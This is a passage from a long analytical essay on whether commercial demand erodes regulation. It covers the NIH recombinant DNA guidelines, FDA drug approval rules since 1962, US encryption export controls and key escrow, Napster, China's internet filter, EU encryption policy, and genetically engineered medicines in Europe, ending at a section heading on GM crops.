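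Privately funded companies were exempt from the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. In *Regulators almost killed biotech before it began*, a blog post about Sally Smith Hughes's history of Genentech, Klee (2025) argues that the company succeeded largely by dodging regulation. Klee says that the conditions on federal grants hampered university teams and the threat of regulation frightened off large drug companies, but neither affected Genentech much. This account is slightly too simple, because Genentech's first $100,000 of venture capital paid for work in Boyer's university laboratory, where the guidelines did apply. That was part of the reason he needed a synthetic gene.

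The restriction probably affected who won the insulin race more than whether anyone finished it. Yi suggests that the outcome might have been different without Asilomar. Genentech had already got around the rules, which slowed its rivals more and so gave it a commercial advantage. It therefore had less reason to fight the guidelines than its expected profits from insulin would suggest.

### Why NIH loosened the rules

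Berg, Fredrickson and many of the other scientists involved say that biologists began with strict rules because they knew very little, and that NIH relaxed them because growing experience showed that the dangers were slight. Looking back after twenty years, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident.

The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, she argues that social interests decided the policy and that the science was too uncertain throughout to dictate any particular one. In her account, companies wanted to proceed and governments feared that other countries would overtake them.

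These explanations predict different things. If evidence led NIH to loosen its rules, it should have acted soon after new findings, starting with the best-understood organisms and keeping its limits where little was known. Countries with the same evidence should also have loosened their rules at about the same time, whether or not they had a biotechnology industry. If commercial competition was the cause, NIH should have loosened the rules as the commercial stakes rose, favoured the experiments companies needed, and acted even where evidence was missing.

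The order in which NIH eased the rules fits both explanations. It started with K-12, the best-studied strain of *E. coli* and the one used in about 80% of all gene-splicing experiments. But Genentech also made its insulin in *E. coli*.

The revision of the rules began too early to fit a purely commercial explanation well. The NIH committee started discussing it in May 1977, and NIH published a first proposal that September, when Genentech was about seventeen months old and had not yet announced a product. The big increase in commercial stakes came later. But companies made their wishes known early. Wright cites a *Washington Post* report from November 1976 that the drug industry was seeking to change the rules, and the minutes of a meeting between health officials and drug manufacturers in October 1978, two months before NIH published the revision.

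Wright's case is strongest on the lack of evidence about the risks. In June 1978 Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and complained that it had no programme to assess the risks. NIH published its plan for such a programme in April 1979, three months after the looser rules took effect. Its clean safety record had been built up under strict precautions, so it was little evidence of what would happen once they were weakened.

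But NIH had other evidence. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene to make a protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a natural animal gene cloned by accident was unlikely to make its protein in *E. coli*. That was a good reason to worry less about some of the experiments that had seemed most dangerous in 1975. Yi lists this discovery among the things NIH considered when it began relaxing its rules on DNA from higher organisms.

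Scientists' own impatience also mattered, and it was only partly commercial. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and critic of the research, described his colleagues as "passionately anxious" to proceed. In 1977 researchers in California made a discovery that Wald's colleagues said they could have pursued themselves if Cambridge's city council had not stopped their work for seven months. Harvard lobbied Congress hard for a national law that would override stricter local ones, and it helped to form Friends of DNA, which kept about 75 universities informed. Environmental campaigners suspected NIH of hurrying to soften the guidelines before Congress could extend them to everyone, which NIH denied. Wright counts scientists among the interests that decided the matter, so even if she is right that interests outweighed evidence, it doesn't follow that commercial value outweighed it.

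Wright compares the United States with Britain, where the oversight committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. Unions cared a good deal about hazards at work. Between 1976 and 1978 British policy differed from American policy, though both countries had access to much the same science. This is some evidence that the committee's membership affected the rules, as Wright would expect. After 1978, pressure to deregulate and fear of foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again.

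But that convergence doesn't show that competition was the cause. New evidence about safety also reached both countries and could have persuaded the unions as well as the scientists. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that several industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. Either shared evidence or fear of being left behind could explain this. A better test would be how a country with no prospect of a biotechnology industry changed its rules, or how governments treated a profitable experiment that turned out to be dangerous.

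The evidence probably made it defensible to loosen the rules, and commercial and scientific impatience probably sped this up. Some of the people who first raised the alarm soon changed their minds. By early 1979, Maxine Singer, who had helped start the discussion in 1973, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary, but NIH refused. In February 1982, with the industry booming, its committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments. Despite commercial pressure, rules remained for the experiments people still thought risky.

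The formula for the cost of delay suggests another reason not to give companies too much credit. Because the guidelines didn't bind them, companies had only a modest amount to gain from loosening them. They had much more to lose from the bills in Congress, which would have made controls on private work legally enforceable. If commercial pressure made a large difference anywhere, it was probably in keeping the guidelines from becoming law, though the best-documented lobbying against the bills was by Harvard.

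### The delay and the growth of investment

Walters estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee had set gene-splicing research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". This is an informed guess. He had helped to run the system and thought its caution prudent, so he may have been inclined to underestimate the delay. The effect of the rules is also hard to separate from that of ordinary technical difficulty. Useful products took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted at the time of Asilomar, and Berg and Singer attributed this to experiments that were harder than expected.

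The slowdown would not count as lasting even if the estimate were much higher. Less than eight years passed between the call for a pause and the loose rules of April 1982, and most of the burden had gone before then. By early 1981, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, scientists could do 80 to 85% of experiments at the lowest safety levels, and about 97% needed no approval from NIH. NIH had six people working full-time on the guidelines and spent about $500,000 a year on them.

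*Private knowledge and public policy*, drawing on Wright's work, states that the loosening of the rules in the early 1980s led to increases in both corporate and NIH funding for gene-splicing research, though it gives no figures. By the end of 1992 the United States had more than 1,200 biotechnology companies, which employed 79,000 people, spent about $5 billion a year on research and sold almost $6 billion worth of products.

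Several other things changed at the same time. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered microbes, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent the results of federally funded research. Tax law favoured investors in new companies. Genentech had also shown that bacteria could make human insulin, which would have attracted money under almost any rules. NIH funding rose too, but NIH doesn't invest for profit, and it may simply have been paying for experiments that scientists were now free to propose.

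If loosening the rules brought in some of the money, then the restrictions were part of the reason investors had spent so little before. Genentech's first $100,000 of investment was a very poor measure of the technology's value.

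## Drug approval rules and the demand for new medicines

NIH had dropped most of its gene-splicing precautions by 1982, but the insulin made by gene splicing that went on sale that year still needed FDA approval, like every new drug. Congress wrote the main rule for drug approvals in 1962 and has never repealed it. Lack of demand can't explain why the rule has lasted, because Americans spent about $5.2 billion on prescriptions in 1970 and now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

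### What the 1962 amendments required

Before 1962 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency didn't object within a fixed period, the company could start selling. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drugs he thought were overpriced and often useless, but Congress would probably not have acted without the thalidomide disaster.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used the existing drug law to hold up the application to sell it. The company that applied had meanwhile given the drug to doctors for loosely supervised trials, and about 20,000 Americans took it. The FDA links 17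 births of deformed infants to these trials. In October 1962, both houses of Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments to the drug law.

Congress passed the law in response to thalidomide, a dangerous drug that the FDA had already kept off the market, but the law was aimed mainly at drugs that didn't work. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have been approved even under the law.

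The amendments required a company to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug did what the company claimed. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond. Companies also had to send the agency their plans before testing a drug on people, get the subjects' consent and report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.

A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. If the FDA doesn't object to its plan, the company tries the drug on a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. It then tests the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA staff review the results and decide which uses the company may advertise, although doctors can prescribe the drug for others.

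### Peltzman's estimate of the drugs that never appeared

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He counted only drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. His model was

**n = k × (W − N)**

where n is the number of new drugs in a year, W is the number of drugs that companies want to have available, N is the number they have already developed, and k is the share of the gap that they close in a year. He estimated W from prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier, on the assumption that companies expect the market to stay much as it is. The data for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about two-thirds.

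Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The model had predicted 41 a year for the later period, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments. He estimated that consumers lost $330 million to $400 million a year, after allowing for the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. The loss was roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

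An obvious objection is that the decline began before the amendments. The number of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before they passed. Peltzman replied that changes in demand explained nearly all of this fall, and that his model predicted a recovery to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s. His reply is reasonable, but he had fitted the model to only fifteen years of data, which included the fall, so it isn't surprising that the model could reproduce it.

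Another objection is that the missing drugs may have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. He compared sales one year and four years after launch and found hardly any drop. But doctors may not learn that quickly. Waxman (2003), in *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences*, reports that when the FDA reviewed the 3,443 drugs on the market in 1962, it found 1,099 that nobody could show to be effective for any use. Some were among the 200 bestselling drugs. Waxman was a congressman defending the proof requirement, but these figures suggest that an ineffective drug could sell well for years, which weakens Peltzman's argument.

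Ineffective drugs don't fully explain the decline, though. The FDA reviewed all kinds of drugs, while Peltzman counted only new ingredients, and the expert ratings he examined suggested that less than 10% of those were ineffective. Even if a third of the pre-1962 drugs in his count had been ineffective, companies would still have been introducing about 28 effective ones a year, compared with 16 a year afterwards, effective or not.

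The most serious weakness of Peltzman's model is that it assumes demand pull, meaning that only demand can change the number of new drugs. Its estimate of the amendments' effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that happened after 1962. For example, scientists may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required.

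Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, estimated the effect of regulation by comparing the United States with Britain. Britain had access to the same science and had suffered more from thalidomide, but it didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline, and concluded that the 1962 amendments had raised the average cost of a new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

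That would make regulation responsible for more than a third of the total rise in costs, which is much less than Peltzman's "all". The British comparison has its own problems, including having only two years of data from before 1962. But the estimate may well be too low, because Britain also began checking drugs for safety in 1963, and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States.

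The data ran to 1974, twelve years after the amendments. If the estimates are roughly right, this was a lasting slowdown in a very valuable industry. Some companies avoided the rule by launching their drugs abroad first, but that didn't help American patients.

### AIDS patients and accelerated approval

The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Economists complained about the delay, but this had little effect at first. An essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception by the policy community" of studies of the amendments' drawbacks. Policymakers found it harder to ignore AIDS patients, who could die while a drug was under review.

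The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Patients wanted the same urgency for other drugs. Some formed buyers' clubs to import drugs that the FDA hadn't approved, and in 1988 the agency agreed to let people bring in small amounts for their own use. That October more than a thousand protesters, led by the campaign group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency widened access to experimental drugs and promised shorter trials for deadly diseases.

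In December 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. For serious diseases, a company could win approval by showing that a drug improved a measurement likely to predict a real benefit, such as the number of immune cells in an AIDS patient's blood or the size of a cancer patient's tumour. The company then had to complete further trials to show that patients actually benefited, and the FDA could withdraw approval if they didn't. In 2011 it withdrew approval for treating breast cancer with bevacizumab, one of the world's bestselling cancer drugs.

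Commercial value was only part of the pressure here. AIDS patients wanted to survive, and many of the same activists protested against the price of AZT. The patients were also a small group, each with a great deal at stake, which makes success more likely according to the theories of regulation discussed earlier. Some activists opposed weaker standards of proof. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir early without a larger trial, because patients needed to know whether it worked.

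### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992, Congress addressed the FDA's shortage of reviewers by letting the agency charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines, which by 1997 were twelve months for most applications and six for the most important. The typical review time for a new drug fell from about two years in the early 1990s to about one by the end of the decade. The fees don't account for the whole decrease, because patients were also pressuring the FDA.

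The fee for a full application started at about $100,000 and is now more than $4 million. That is still small compared with the sales a successful drug would lose through delay, because its patent keeps running while the company waits for approval. The lost sales come at the end of the patent, when sales are often highest. In 1984 Congress reduced this loss by letting companies recover some of the patent time spent on testing and review, again without changing the proof requirement.

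Faster review removed only part of the delay, because research and trials took up most of the ten or more years between the laboratory and the market.

### American and European approval dates

In the 1960s and 1970s the United States was often slower than other countries to approve new drugs, a delay critics called the drug lag. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain.

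More recent comparisons show the opposite. Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues (2025), in *PP70 Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances*, found that of the new medicines approved from 2018 to November 2023, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had both approved 237. The FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% of these and the EMA for 11%. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the FDA had approved 15 of 17 drugs first, and that the two exceptions were from 1995 and 1996.

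Companies often apply to the FDA before the EMA, but this explains little of the gap between US and European approval dates. For cancer drugs in the 2010s, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that the FDA received applications a median of only 20 days before the EMA. The median review took 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe, where the European Commission also has to confirm the EMA's recommendation.

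Both agencies require proof that a drug works, so a government can evidently shorten a long delay without dropping that requirement. It is less clear that industry money shortened the delay, because European companies pay fees too.

### Thalidomide's return

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to leprosy patients to help them sleep and found that it quickly relieved a painful complication of the disease. By the mid-1990s some AIDS patients were getting it through buyers' clubs to treat severe weight loss. The FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication in 1998. Celgene, which sold it, had to register doctors, pharmacists and patients. Women taking it who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

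Leprosy is rare in the United States, so the market for thalidomide as a leprosy treatment was tiny. In 1999, researchers reported that thalidomide helped about a third of patients with advanced multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after other treatments had failed. Doctors could already prescribe it for myeloma, and the FDA approved it for newly diagnosed cases in 2006. Celgene had also developed a chemical relative, lenalidomide, which the FDA first approved in 2005. Its sales reached about $12.8 billion in 2021.

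Thalidomide had little commercial value as a sedative because there were plenty of other sedatives. It became valuable when doctors found uses for which there was no good substitute. This fits the claim that value weakens restrictions, but the drug was first approved before it had a large market. The FDA also approved it under the 1962 rule, with stricter controls than it places on most medicines.

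### The vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would shorten reviews from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or American manufacturing. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. They included weight-loss drugs from Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly.

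The FDA's priority voucher program didn't change the standard of proof. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that by March 2026 the FDA had approved four voucher drugs within two months and rejected another. But critics suspected that, when deciding whose drugs to review first, the agency favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices.

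The scheme was also much less durable than the 1962 rule. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved it and had awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, but the health department says the pilot is continuing. Nine remaining products may return to ordinary review times, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

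### Why large companies can live with the rule

Drug companies have good reason to want faster reviews, but less reason to want the approval rules repealed. Peltzman noted that FDA approval provides a certification that a private company would struggle to match. If a private tester sold its findings to patients, others could use them without paying, and if drug companies paid for the tests, people might not trust the results. He recognised that certification could in principle have raised demand enough to produce more new drugs, but his figures suggest that, for the industry as a whole, the costs of the rules were larger than this benefit.

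Large companies could still benefit if the cost of trials drove out smaller ones, and many smaller American companies stopped trying to discover new drugs after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues report that average annual sales per new drug rose from $1.7 million for drugs launched in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those launched in 1967–71. Less competition may have contributed to this rise, but the whole market was growing, and Peltzman found that each new drug's share of prescriptions had hardly changed.

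A safety rule can keep out a rival more directly. In 2014, the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, accusing it of using the safety controls on thalidomide and lenalidomide as an excuse not to sell Mylan the samples it needed for testing. Celgene denied wrongdoing and later settled.

Companies that had already paid for their trials had little reason to want the 1962 rule repealed, which would explain why so much commercial pressure focused on deadlines, fees and special procedures. The evidence doesn't prove that large companies kept the rule in place, since memories of thalidomide might have been enough to preserve it.

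## Encryption, file sharing and restrictions on the internet

If demand can ever defeat a rule through evasion alone, it should do so on the internet, where evasion is easier. In the 1990s, anyone who wanted restricted software could often download it free, while an AIDS patient who wanted an unapproved drug had to find a buyers' club and wait for a parcel.

### American controls on strong encryption

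Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys and about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys. There are far too many 128-bit keys for any computer to try them all.

Governments were almost the only users of good encryption until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages. The United States classed encryption products as munitions, and in the early 1990s it refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad because it would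 make foreign targets harder to spy on.

Americans could legally use any encryption in the United States, but the export rules affected them too. Large companies such as Microsoft and Apple made weaker versions of their products for foreign buyers, and Netscape did the same with its web browser. Many other companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to everybody.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls. Federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow, so that police with a court order could listen in. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that people could use its encryption without giving the government a way to listen in.

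The administration tried to get companies to hold the keys instead. In October 1996 it offered to let them export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way to recover keys. It also moved commercial encryption off the munitions list that year. In 1998 it dropped the condition on 56-bit exports, and in January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers. Some controls remained, including those on sales to sanctioned countries.

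### What evasion achieved

People were getting around the export controls long before 2000. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that soon spread around the world. Phil Karn, an engineer, found that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. American software companies partnered with foreign suppliers, who added strong encryption to American products abroad. By June 1999, according to a George Washington University study that Kehl and colleagues cite, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products.

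The controls still had some effect, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, and several remembered PGP as far too difficult for ordinary users. Stewart Baker, the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA) in the early 1990s, told them that the agency expected criminals and enthusiasts to write their own encryption, and would happily have accepted this in exchange for a guarantee that no company with annual revenue above $10 million would ever try.

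By that standard the controls worked reasonably well for several years. Experts could get strong encryption by evading the controls, but the mass market had to wait for large companies to supply it, and those companies had too much to lose to break the law. Some of the weak encryption outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the export-grade type of key from the 1990s, which by then took only hours to crack.

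### What ended the controls

Demand for secure online payments probably would not have ended the export controls by itself, because the government could have exempted banks and shops and kept the general rule. Online shops needed encryption, since few people would send a credit card number over an open network. But the government had always been more lenient about products that protected financial information, and in 1998 it loosened the rules further for banking and payments. Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the dispute with helping to start the internet economy, and name eBay, PayPal and Amazon among the companies that depended on secure transactions, but all three were founded while the export controls were still in force.

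Software companies had a broader complaint. They wanted to sell one product with strong encryption everywhere, and they argued that foreign customers would otherwise buy from someone else. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute made a very rough forecast that export controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years. An official advisory committee offered better evidence that year, reporting that many business customers would refuse to buy software without strong encryption.

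Jarvis and Martin conclude that key escrow most likely ended because the industry feared losing foreign markets. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and described PGP as background noise. Microsoft led the lobbying, largely through trade associations. Baker recalled that nobody examined the industry's claims very closely, and that nobody would have trusted the NSA's view of the market anyway.

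The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and some of the interviewees had worked for the industry side. They also concern key escrow, which the administration had abandoned by about the end of 1997, rather than the export controls, which lasted two years longer. This difference matters most for judging the role of the courts. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. Another court dismissed a similar case brought by Karn. McConnell said policymakers' briefings on key escrow never treated these cases as important. But in May 1999 an appeals court sided with Bernstein, four months before the White House announced it would drop most export controls. The courts may therefore have mattered more to the export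 rules than to key escrow.

Congress also put pressure on the administration. By the late 1990s, 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The bill never became law, but the administration had good reason to think that Congress might act if it didn't.

Easy copying made the industry's argument much stronger. If only American companies had been able to write good encryption software, foreign customers would have had to take the weak version, and the controls would have cost the industry much less. A common international policy might have had a similar effect. The United States sought one, but in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it. Copying and foreign competition made the controls look futile, and the companies losing sales had the money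 and connections to get them removed. I don't think the apparent futility or the companies' influence alone would have ended the controls as early as 2000.

### Whether the controls collapsed within five years

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues include the munitions classification and the Clipper Chip among efforts that "collapsed within five years". That is true of key escrow, which lasted from 1993 to about 1997, but not of the export controls. The rules of January 2000 came nearly seven years after the Clipper announcement and more than eight years after the release of PGP, and the munitions classification is older than both. Barnett and colleagues also mention the prosecution of developers, but in the best-known case the government investigated Zimmermann for three years and never charged him.

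The slowdown still didn't last in the sense used here. Ordinary people had little use for encryption before the web became popular in the mid-1990s, and companies could sell them strong products worldwide by 2000. Later events suggest that buyers' demand for encryption was narrower than the industry had implied. Apple and Google didn't announce that they would encrypt phones by default until 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had damaged trust in American technology companies. For most of the years in between, no export rule prevented them from doing this earlier.

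### Napster and licensed streaming

Many more people wanted free music than wanted encryption, but they never formed a comparable lobby. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. It kept a central index of who had which song, so a court could stop it by acting against one company. Record companies sued, and Napster shut down in July 2001 after losing in court.

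Grokster and similar file-sharing programs had no central index, and the companies behind them argued that they couldn't control what users copied. In 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a company is liable if it distributes such software with the aim of promoting infringement. Grokster closed that year, but people went on sharing music through other programs. The record industry had also sued thousands of individual users, but that didn't stop file sharing either.

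File sharing was enormously valuable to its users (a large V in the earlier formula), but its makers could capture very little of that value (an s close to zero), because the attraction was that the songs were free. The record companies, whose sales were at stake, had much more reason than the makers to pay for lawyers and lobbyists. People evaded the restrictions on file sharing, but Congress didn't legalise it.

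Licensed services eventually drew most listeners away from file sharing. Apple began selling individual songs for 99 cents in 2003, and Spotify launched in 2008, letting people stream a huge catalogue for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. These services gave people most of what they had wanted from Napster, cheaply enough that copying was hardly worth the trouble.

Worldwide recorded-music revenue peaked in 1999 at between $22 billion and $25 billion, depending on the treatment of exchange rates. It had fallen to $14 billion by 2014, when CDs were still the largest source of income, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. Spotify had about 15 million subscribers around then and 263 million in 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* reports that 837 million people now use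 paid music subscriptions and that streaming brings in 69.6% of the industry's revenue.

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American prices have almost doubled since 1999, so the industry still earns roughly a quarter to a third less in real terms than it did at its peak. Copying is only part of the reason. In the 1990s, people temporarily raised sales by buying CDs of albums they already owned on vinyl, and online shops later let them buy one song instead of a whole album. But the threat of copying probably also limited what licensed services could charge, which made it cheaper to obey the law even though the law itself stayed in place.

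### China's filtering system

In 1993 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. The hardest test of this claim is China's filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, which checks traffic crossing the country's borders and blocks foreign websites the government objects to. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have been blocked since 2009, and most Google services since 2014. Users can often get through with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad.

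So the technical part of Gilmore's claim is roughly true, but most Chinese internet users don't try to get around the blocks. They can search with Baidu, talk and pay with WeChat, and watch videos on several domestic sites. For most purposes these are close substitutes for the blocked services, so a VPN has little value to people who mainly want to chat, shop or be entertained. The main thing the domestic services lack is uncensored political information, for which demand seems to be weak.

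For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet filter. Nearly half never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. But when the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it afterwards. Censorship was therefore partly responsible for the low demand, since people hadn't learned the value of uncensored news.

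People are more likely to evade a government block on something they already use and can't easily replace. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018) that the block led many users to get VPNs, which they also used to join Twitter and Facebook.

China's internet filter has lasted partly because the country has good domestic services, which the filter helped to create by keeping out foreign competitors. The owners of those services now benefit from keeping the filter, while the companies that lose most from it are foreign and have little influence in Beijing. The government also punishes people who sell unauthorised VPNs and requires domestic platforms to censor their own users. The domestic services make the filter much easier to enforce, because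 the authorities only have to stop the minority who still want to get past it.

### New demands for access to encrypted data

The American government's retreat in 2000 didn't settle whether officials should be able to read encrypted data. The NSA seems to have kept seeking access in secret. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to break widely used encryption and insert weaknesses into commercial products. Jarvis and Martin suggest the agency may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument.

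Britain has tried to get access to encrypted data openly. A 2016 law lets ministers issue a *technical capability notice*, which can require a company to remove encryption it has applied to users' data. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that the notice obliges the company to be able to help when officials have a warrant, but doesn't itself authorise surveillance.

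Around the end of 2024 the government served such a notice on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so that even Apple can't read it. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. After American objections, Britain dropped its first demand, which had covered users in other countries, and later issued a second one covering only British users. Singh reports in *Apple vs UK Government* that Apple is challenging that too.

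In November 2026 a tribunal made the government confirm that it had served a notice on Apple, but it didn't cancel the order. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that British users still can't use the feature and that a final hearing in the privacy groups' case is expected in 2027. A restriction on strong encryption has therefore lasted almost two years in a rich country, despite opposition from one of the world's most valuable companies. Apple's direct losses are probably small, though, because the feature is optional and few customers are likely to give up their iPhones over it. Apple had much more to lose from a demand that would have weakened its products worldwide, and American pressure ended that demand.

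In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, including on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Companies would have had to check messages on the user's own phone before encrypting them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that in October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed dropping mandatory scanning. Denmark cited persistent concerns about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the technology's reliability, but not lost sales.

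A temporary law that let companies voluntarily scan messages expired in April 2026, after the European Parliament refused by a single vote to extend it. In July the EU restored it until April 2028, this time excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded them from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In late November, Rudl reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) that the talks had stalled over Parliament's demand that scanning be limited to specific suspects and approved by a judge. The next round was due on 8 December.

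Jim Dempsey, a veteran of the 1990s campaign, told Jarvis and Martin that the main difference today is inertia, which now favours industry. In the 1990s, strong encryption would stay hard to export unless the government changed its rules. Now billions of people already have it, and a government that wants access has to take it away from them.

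## Genetically engineered medicines and crops in Europe

European governments stopped most genetically modified crops before anyone in Europe had planted them, so they rarely had to take them away from farmers who were already growing them. Over the same decades they approved many medicines made in much the same way. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*, give human insulin as an example of transgenesis, the transfer of genes from one species to another, which biologists also used to make the first modified crops. The technique, region and period were the same, but the medicines did far more for their buyers than the crops did for shoppers. No other case comes as close to a controlled experiment on commercial value, although medicines and crops also differ in where the modified organisms live and who decides whether to use them.

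### Medicines and cheese

Britain approved insulin from genetically engineered bacteria in 1982, and other European countries soon followed. Insulin keeps many diabetics alive, but most patients could manage on insulin from pigs, which limited the commercial value of the new version. It caused fewer allergic reactions than pig insulin and did not depend on slaughterhouses.

Growth hormone is a clearer case. Until 1985 doctors treated children who lacked it with hormone from the pituitary glands of corpses. They stopped after several patients died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a brain disease that some of the glands had carried. Genetically engineered bacteria then became the only good source. Many people with haemophilia had caught HIV from donated blood, so patients had a similar reason to welcome a clotting protein made in modified cells.

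Europeans also accepted one product of genetic engineering in their food. Chymosin is the enzyme that curdles milk, and cheesemakers traditionally got it from the stomachs of calves. By the 1970s there weren't enough calves to meet demand, and the substitutes from ordinary moulds could make cheese bitter. Around 1990 companies began to produce chymosin in modified microbes. Britain allowed it in 1991, but France and Germany didn't until the late 1990s. Cheesemakers now use it for much of the world's hard cheese. The microbes stay in the factory and EU law treats the enzyme as a processing aid, so the cheese doesn't have to be labelled as genetically modified, and many Europeans who say they avoid modified food have presumably eaten it.

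### How governments stopped the crops

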